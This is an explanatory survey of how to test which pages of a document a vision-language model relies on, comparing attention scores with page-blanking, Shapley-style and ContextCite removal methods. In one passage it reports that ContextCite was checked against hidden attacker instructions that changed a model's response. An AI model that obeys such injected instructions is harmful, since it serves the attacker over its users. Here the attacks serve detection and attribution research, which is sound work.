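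Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sort errors with a series of follow-up questions. In their examples, they ask a model for a fact about something in a photograph, such as where an insect is native. They first discard any question a model can answer when given a blank white image instead. They then ask the model whether the photograph shows the correct species or person, and repeat the question with three wrong names. To pass, the model must say yes to the right name and no to the others. If it passes but answered the original question wrongly, they ask that question again with the name included.

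The results varied across four models and two datasets:

- In 6.4% to 26.4% of cases, the model did not reliably recognize the subject.
- In 13.0% to 21.3%, it recognized the subject and answered correctly once the question included the name.
- In 36.8% to 63.8%, it recognized the subject but still answered wrongly with the name supplied, which suggests that it did not know the fact.

When the model answered correctly once it was given the subject's name, it could recognize the subject and recall the fact but had failed to connect them. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues stress that these are practical categories, not proven causes. For example, a model may recognize an insect well enough to accept its name but not well enough to retrieve facts about it.

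Their questions require facts that aren't in the image, whereas a document question usually has its answer on the page. *Read Before You Use* (2026) describes follow-up questions that suit documents better. A language model lists up to four facts needed to determine the answer, then writes one short question about each. Each question includes a cue to where the fact is and requires no counting, comparison or calculation. For the operating margin, one might be "What revenue does the table on page 7 give?" If the model answers the questions about revenue and profit correctly but gets the margin wrong, the error probably wasn't caused by small print.

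Such a question can also make the fact easier to find, since it points to the right table. A correct reply shows that the model can read the figure, but not that it did so when it answered the original question.

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) separates errors in which the model's visual vectors lack the necessary evidence from errors in which they contain it but the model doesn't use it. In one example, a traffic light is red and the model answers "green". The method varies how prominent the evidence is without changing the correct answer, and uses the results to set limits on how common the second kind of error is. The paper finds that failure to use the evidence is the main problem, which argues against poor vision as the usual explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model reasons badly or answers from memory.

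A test that isolates memory needs questions the model can already answer and a source that contradicts what it knows. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses this design with famous people and landmarks. It gives the model a plausible but false statement, such as a wrong birth year, and keeps only the cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact without that statement. More than 1,000 cases remained for each model.

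The same design would work for page attention. A researcher could choose a report whose margin the model can already give without the document, change the margin printed on page 7, and ask for the margin according to the report. If the model still gave the old margin while 60% of its page attention fell on page 7, and could read the new one when asked directly, the attention score would have misidentified the source of the answer.

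## Testing reliance by removing pages

The most direct way to test whether a model relied on a page is to blank that page and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. This takes at least one extra run of the model for each page, and it can give a false result when two pages contain the same fact. Attention weights take much less computation to obtain, so researchers have checked how well the weights predict the effect of removing a page. They do nearly as well as removal tests in some models, but badly in others unless someone first works out which attention heads to use.

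### Blanking one page

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, describe a removal test that works for text, images, audio and video. Applied to page 7 of the annual report, it has four steps:

1. The model answers with all 20 pages in place, and the researcher saves the answer.
2. The model processes the pages, the question and the saved answer together, and the researcher records the probability it gives to each answer token.
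3. The researcher replaces page 7 with a blank image of the same size and repeats step 2 with the same saved answer.
4. The difference between the two average log-probabilities is the drop for page 7.

If the answer y has T tokens and x stands for the pages and question, the average is

ℓ(y | x) = (1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, earlier answer tokens)

and the drop for page i is

Δᵢ = ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x with page i blank)

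Suppose "12", ".4" and "%" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99 with every page intact, and 0.09, 0.10 and 0.97 with page 7 blank. The average log-probabilities are −0.11 and −1.58, so the drop is 1.47 nats per token. Almost all of it comes from the digits, because a margin is nearly always a percentage and "%" is therefore easy to predict without page 7. In a full sentence, predictable words such as "the" would lower the average drop further, so scoring only the number's tokens makes sense.

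Keeping the answer fixed avoids having to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also reveals partial reliance. If blanking page 7 lowered the probability of "12" from 0.90 to 0.60, the model would still write "12", but the drop would show that it relied partly on that page.

The blank page has to be the same size as the original so that later pages keep their positions. Deleting a page would shift them, which could change the answer by itself. Yan and colleagues insert the blank before the vision encoder processes the image, so no other page's tokens can incorporate page 7's content during prefill. The test can therefore identify the page that supplied a fact, even if the model normally retrieves that fact from a later page's tokens.

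The result also depends on what replaces the hidden content. When Yan and colleagues replaced every token of a random text passage with the same average vector, the loss rose by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage they hid. With blank tokens, it rose by 0.03. The average vectors were so unlike normal input that the test measured the damage they caused, not the role of the passage. Yan and colleagues replace images with black ones, but white seems more natural for pages because real documents contain blank white pages.

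Keeping the answer fixed can also hide reliance on a page. In *ContextCite*, a paper on removing parts of a text, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the source of the birth year may hardly affect the second sentence, because the first still supplies the year. Likewise, a saved note of the revenue and operating profit would keep "12.4%" probable even with both source pages blank. Scoring the note as well, or letting the model write the whole answer again without the page, solves this problem.

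### Control pages and the no-document run

Blanking any page may disturb the answer slightly, so the drop for page 7 needs a comparison. Yan and colleagues also hide the same number of randomly chosen items, subtract that drop from the original one, and call the difference the lift. In their document test, each question came with 15 excerpts from a long document, about ten text passages and five images. Hiding the two excerpts that received the most attention from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.42 nats per token, which is like multiplying every token's probability by 0.66. Hiding two random excerpts lowered it by 0.08, which is like multiplying by 0.93.

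These controls match the number of excerpts but not their size, and an image can take hundreds of tokens while a text passage takes a few dozen. For pages, a better control is an unrelated page with the same number of image tokens. Averaging over several control pages reduces the effect of any one page that happens to matter.

Blanking every page shows how much the answer depends on the document as a whole. If "12.4%" stays just as probable, the model probably knew the figure already or could guess it from the question. Blanking only page 7 will then barely lower its probability, even though that page contains the answer.

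The no-document run can mislead in two ways. The model may have learned the margin in training but need the company's name to produce it, and the blank pages no longer supply the name. Putting the name in the question solves this. Pages can also have opposite effects that cancel out. If page 7 raises the answer's log-probability by 2 and the table of 2022 margins on page 6 lowers it by 2, blanking every page leaves it unchanged, although each of the two affects it.

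Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) raise this second problem for single images in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*. They note that a word's probability may rise and then fall as parts of the image are restored, so comparing only the complete image with an empty one is unreliable. They instead restore the image region by region and sum, over all steps, how far the probability is above its lowest value. A word that doesn't depend on the image should have a total near zero.

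### When two pages matter

Removing one page at a time fails when two pages each contain the answer. If pages 2 and 7 both state the 12.4% margin, blanking either one alone doesn't change the model's answer, so both pages get a score of zero.

In another report, page 7 gives the revenue and page 9 gives the operating profit, and the model needs both to answer the question. Blanking either page prevents the model from answering correctly, so each page seems to account for the whole answer.

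A keep-one test reverses these results. It blanks every page except one and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Each page passes if either is enough on its own, and neither passes if the model needs both.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, gives each page its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the pages. If either page is enough, the page added first gets full credit, and each page comes first in half of the orders. If the model needs both, the page added second gets full credit. Each page gets 0.5 in both cases, because a correct answer counts as 1 in the table and a wrong one as 0.

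| | Remove one | Keep one | Shapley value | Possible attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 45%, 45% |
| Both pages are needed | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 45%, 45% |

The Shapley value finds the right pages but can't distinguish two pages that hold copies of the same fact from two that each hold half of a calculation. Attention can't reliably do so either, since a model might divide its attention equally between the pages in both cases. However, attention can flag pages that a remove-one test scores as zero.

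In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) run a model with two inputs together and with each input alone, then compare the answers. If each input alone gives the same answer as the two together, either was enough. If neither does, the model needed both. If only one does, they attribute the answer to that input.

They tested ten models on whole inputs, such as a text and an image, and not on pages. The results show that both situations are common:

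| Task and inputs | Either was enough | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 19.6% | 38.0% |
| Parity of a function, from text and an image with the same information | 80.9% | 0.2% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and an image with the same information | 54.6% | 10.9% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of three camera views | 59.3% | 4.9% |

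For the driving questions, annotators had marked the camera view that supported the answer, so only one of the two sets contained the marked evidence. Accuracy was typically 27.9 percentage points higher with that set than with the other. But for most questions the models gave the same answer with either set, so removing the marked evidence would not have changed the answer.

Asking a model which inputs it needs is a poor substitute for testing it. When asked, the models answered that they needed both inputs for only 14.3% of the film questions, while tests by Javadov and colleagues put the figure at 38.0%. In a typical setting on that task, restoring a missing input changed the answer 70.1% of the time, but the model predicted a change only 9.6% of the time. The researchers counted any difference in the list of genres as a change, but a more lenient rule lowered the 70.1% only to 62.9%.

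The rule doesn't include a run with neither input, so it also classes an answer from memory as one for which either input was enough. A keep-one test on a long document has a further drawback, since it blanks nearly all the pages and leaves an input unlike any real report. Removing the two pages separately and together, then blanking the whole document, avoids both problems:

| What the model needs | Page 2 blank | Page 7 blank | Both blank | All pages blank |
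|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 7 only | Same answer | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Either page | Same answer | Same answer | Changes | Changes |
| Both pages | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Either page, or another page with the same fact | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Changes |
| No page (memory) | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |

### Removing random combinations

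Testing every combination of pages would settle the matter, but a 20-page report has about a million combinations and a 100-page report has about 10³⁰. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced for text, tests a random sample instead:

1. It splits the text into sources, usually sentences, and keeps or removes each one at random with equal probability.
2. It measures the probability p of the original answer with that combination of sources.
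3. It repeats this, typically 32 times.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. This suits the problem because most statements depend on only a few sources. It also needs few runs. In one example, 32 were enough to score 98 sentences. The same runs can score every statement in an answer, and they can be done in parallel.

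Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on texts in which an attacker had hidden instructions to change a model's response. This is a useful check because the researchers know what caused the response. In one set of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90.

The linear model assumes that each source adds a fixed amount, which is wrong for both of the two-page cases above. Fitting it to the answer's score over all four combinations gives each page a weight of 0.5 in both cases. The linear model therefore predicts that blanking one page lowers the score by 0.5, but the score actually stays the same in one case and falls to zero in the other.

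More copies make the problem worse. If five pages state the margin, a random combination removes all of them only one time in 32, and more than a third of samples of 32 combinations would contain no such case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random removals and checking whether the fitted model predicts their effects.

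Kernel SHAP, an established way to estimate Shapley values, uses a similar regression but gives the most weight to combinations that keep or remove very few sources. With 20 pages, a combination that removes one page has a weight of 0.05, and one that removes ten has a weight of about one millionth. In the ContextCite experiments, weighting all combinations equally identified more influential sources, especially with few runs.

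### Attention compared with removal in text

The ContextCite experiments also included a score much like the pooled page score. The researchers averaged attention over all heads and layers, then added it up for each sentence. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries.

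Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly with Phi-3-mini. Attention rollout, which traces content through the layers, also did worse than ContextCite throughout.

The failure in Phi could mean that its attention weights contain little information about reliance, or that averaging all the heads hides it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested this with a method called AT2. It scores source i as

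τᵢ = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(i)

where aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the answer's tokens, and θₕ is a learned weight for that head. Setting all the weights equal gives ordinary pooled attention. A head can also have a negative weight, so that attending to a source lowers its score.

To learn the weights, the researchers measured the answer's probability after each of 32 random removals for 2,000 examples. They adjusted the weights so that the scores best predicted those probabilities. This takes about 64,000 model runs, the same number ContextCite would use on 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one run.

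AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where pooled attention again did poorly. The attention weights therefore did contain information about what the model relied on, but it was spread over many heads, some much more useful than others. Head weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the test task. In Phi-3.5-mini the most useful heads were in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread across the model.

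AT2 learns its weights from the effects of removal, whereas retrieval heads are selected by their attention to labeled evidence. A head that attends to evidence the model already knows would score well as a retrieval head but would not help AT2 predict the effect of removing that evidence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses that better head weights can't fix. The score adds up separate contributions, so it misses interactions such as two sources repeating one fact. Attention also helps produce the full set of probabilities for the next token, not just the token the model writes. If a model gives "12" a probability of 0.5 and "11" a probability of 0.4, it may attend to the pages that support each figure. The 2022 table on page 6 would then have a high attention share even though it made "12" less likely.

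### Attention compared with removal in documents with images

OmniTrace is closer to the case of page images. It averages attention over all heads in the last third of the layers, then sums it over each source's tokens and the answer's tokens. Yan and colleagues tested it on 400 document questions, each with 15 excerpts. They hid the two excerpts that each method ranked highest and measured how much more effect this had than hiding two random ones.

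| Method | Extra runs per question | Lift, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Lift, MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between excerpt and answer | 0 | 0.216 | 0.248 |
| Attention, late layers | 0 | 0.351 | 0.105 |
| Attention, learned head weights | 0 | 0.374 | 0.432 |
| Removing each excerpt in turn | 16 | 0.368 | 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 33 | 0.389 | 0.453 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, plain attention achieved 95% of the lift achieved by removing each excerpt in turn, and it needed no extra runs. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, it achieved 23% and did worse than a simple comparison of meaning. Yan and colleagues had chosen the late layers using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so that choice evidently suited Qwen better.

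Learning the head weights from removals, as AT2 does, raised the MiniCPM result to 96%. About four fifths of the learned weight was outside the late layers. The training takes 32 extra runs per training question, or 12,800 for 400 questions, and each new model needs its own training. The comparison also favors the two removal methods, because they choose excerpts by the same operation that the test uses to judge them.

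Yan and colleagues compared the same rankings with human evidence labels and found the opposite order. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, plain attention ranked the excerpts people had marked as evidence above the others with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for ContextCite and 0.72 for removing each excerpt in turn. Removal still better identified what the model relied on, so a good score against page labels is weak support for a claim about reliance.

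Attention scores also tended to be higher for longer excerpts. Their rank correlation with the number of tokens in an excerpt was 0.51, compared with only 0.09 for the measured effect of removing the excerpt. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60, and reduced the lift to 0.224. With learned head weights, the correlation was 0.08 without any correction for size, so the heads that responded to size were evidently not the most useful for predicting reliance.

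The total attention from a sentence to all the excerpts was also correlated with how much the sentence depended on them, with a rank correlation of 0.60 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. This supports reporting the total alongside each page's share of it.

Video can test how repeated information affects these methods, since neighboring seconds often show nearly the same thing. Yan and colleagues blacked out the one-second segments that each method ranked highest. When they hid 10% of a video's length, ranking by plain attention in MiniCPM-o 4.5 had 27% of the lift of ranking by removing each second in turn. When they hid half of the video, attention had almost twice the lift of the remove-one method. A likely reason is that removing a single second has little effect when its neighbors show the same scene, so the remove-one method ranks the whole scene low, while attention can still give every second of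 it a high score. The same could happen in a report that repeats its main figures on many pages.

### Combining keeping and removing

Chen and colleagues combine the keep-one and remove-one ideas in a method called EAGLE, which they tested on single images. It divides an image into about 64 regions and ranks them one at a time. For each possible set of regions, it adds the probability of the answer's tokens when the model is given only that set to the drop in probability when the model is given only the remaining regions.

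With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image captions, using only one of these quantities improved one kind of result at the expense of the other:

| What the search uses | Average probability as top regions return (higher is better) | Average probability as top regions disappear (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Removing only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

In the two-page cases, the two quantities add up to 1 for each page, whether either page alone is enough or the model needs both. Like the Shapley value, their sum identifies the pages the model relies on but doesn't show whether it needs one or both. Reporting the two quantities separately would preserve that information.

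EAGLE's search is slow. Chen and colleagues calculate that ranking n regions takes n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 210 for a 20-page document and 5,050 for a 100-page one. EAGLE took 436 seconds on an image caption, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for two gradient-based methods, though it used much less memory (18 gigabytes compared with 47 and 97). It also gave better rankings, but the comparison didn't include raw attention weights, so it doesn't test whether attention predicts reliance.

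Building a set one region at a time can miss regions that help only in combination. If the model needs both page 7 and page 9, keeping either one alone doesn't help, so a search that scores pages by keeping them won't favor either one at first. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring whole sets of a fixed size. Its method, TRACE, samples random sets, keeps the best ones, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. The basic amount of computation depends on the number of sets sampled, not on the number of regions, which would help with long documents.

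### Where page-level evidence is missing

None of these comparisons blanks whole pages of a long document and compares the effect with each page's share of attention. ContextCite and AT2 deal with text, EAGLE and TRACE with regions of single images, and OmniTrace with 15 excerpts per question. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* removed pages that annotators had marked, rather than those that had received the most attention.

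A page contains much more than an excerpt. Blanking page 7 removes the company's name and the note on units along with the margin, so a large drop doesn't show which of them mattered. A page in a long report also appears alongside far more than 14 others, and more of them are likely to repeat the same fact. Attention might predict the effect of removing pages better or worse than the effect of removing excerpts, and the results for Qwen and MiniCPM suggest that this would depend on the model.

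### A combined procedure

Attention and removal work well together because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Attention ranks every page at little cost, and removal then tests the few pages at the top. For the annual report, the procedure could be:

1. **Record the starting point (one run).** Save the answer, choose the tokens to score, and measure their probability with every page intact.
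2. **Blank the whole document (one run).** If the figure stays equally probable, the model probably didn't need the pages, though opposite effects may have canceled out.
3. **Rank the pages by attention (no extra runs).** Use pages of equal size and, if possible, heads that have predicted removal well in the same model. Take the top three pages.
4. **Blank each of the three pages separately (six runs).** Do the same with three unrelated pages of the same size, and look for drops clearly larger than theirs.
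5. **Blank all three together (one run).** If this lowers the probability about as much as blanking the whole document, the three pages probably account for the answer.
6. **Blank them in pairs (three runs).** This is useful when blanking all three has a large effect but blanking each one separately does not, which suggests that two or more pages repeat the fact.
7. **Change the figure on the page (one run).** Let the model answer again from the start. If it repeats the old figure, it may have remembered it or found it on another page.

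This takes 13 runs for a document of any length. Blanking each page in turn, plus one run with all pages intact, would take 21 runs for a 20-page report and 101 for a 100-page report. It would still miss reliance on facts that appear on more than one page, and blanking every pair of pages in the 100-page report would take another 4,950 runs.

The procedure can fail at step 3 if attention ranks an important page too low. Step 5 helps to detect this. If blanking the top three pages has little effect but blanking the whole document has a large one, the answer depends on a lower-ranked page, possibly one that repeats the fact. Measuring attention again with the top three pages blank may reveal that page, because the model may now attend to the copy. Searching for "12.4%" is quicker if the document has searchable text.
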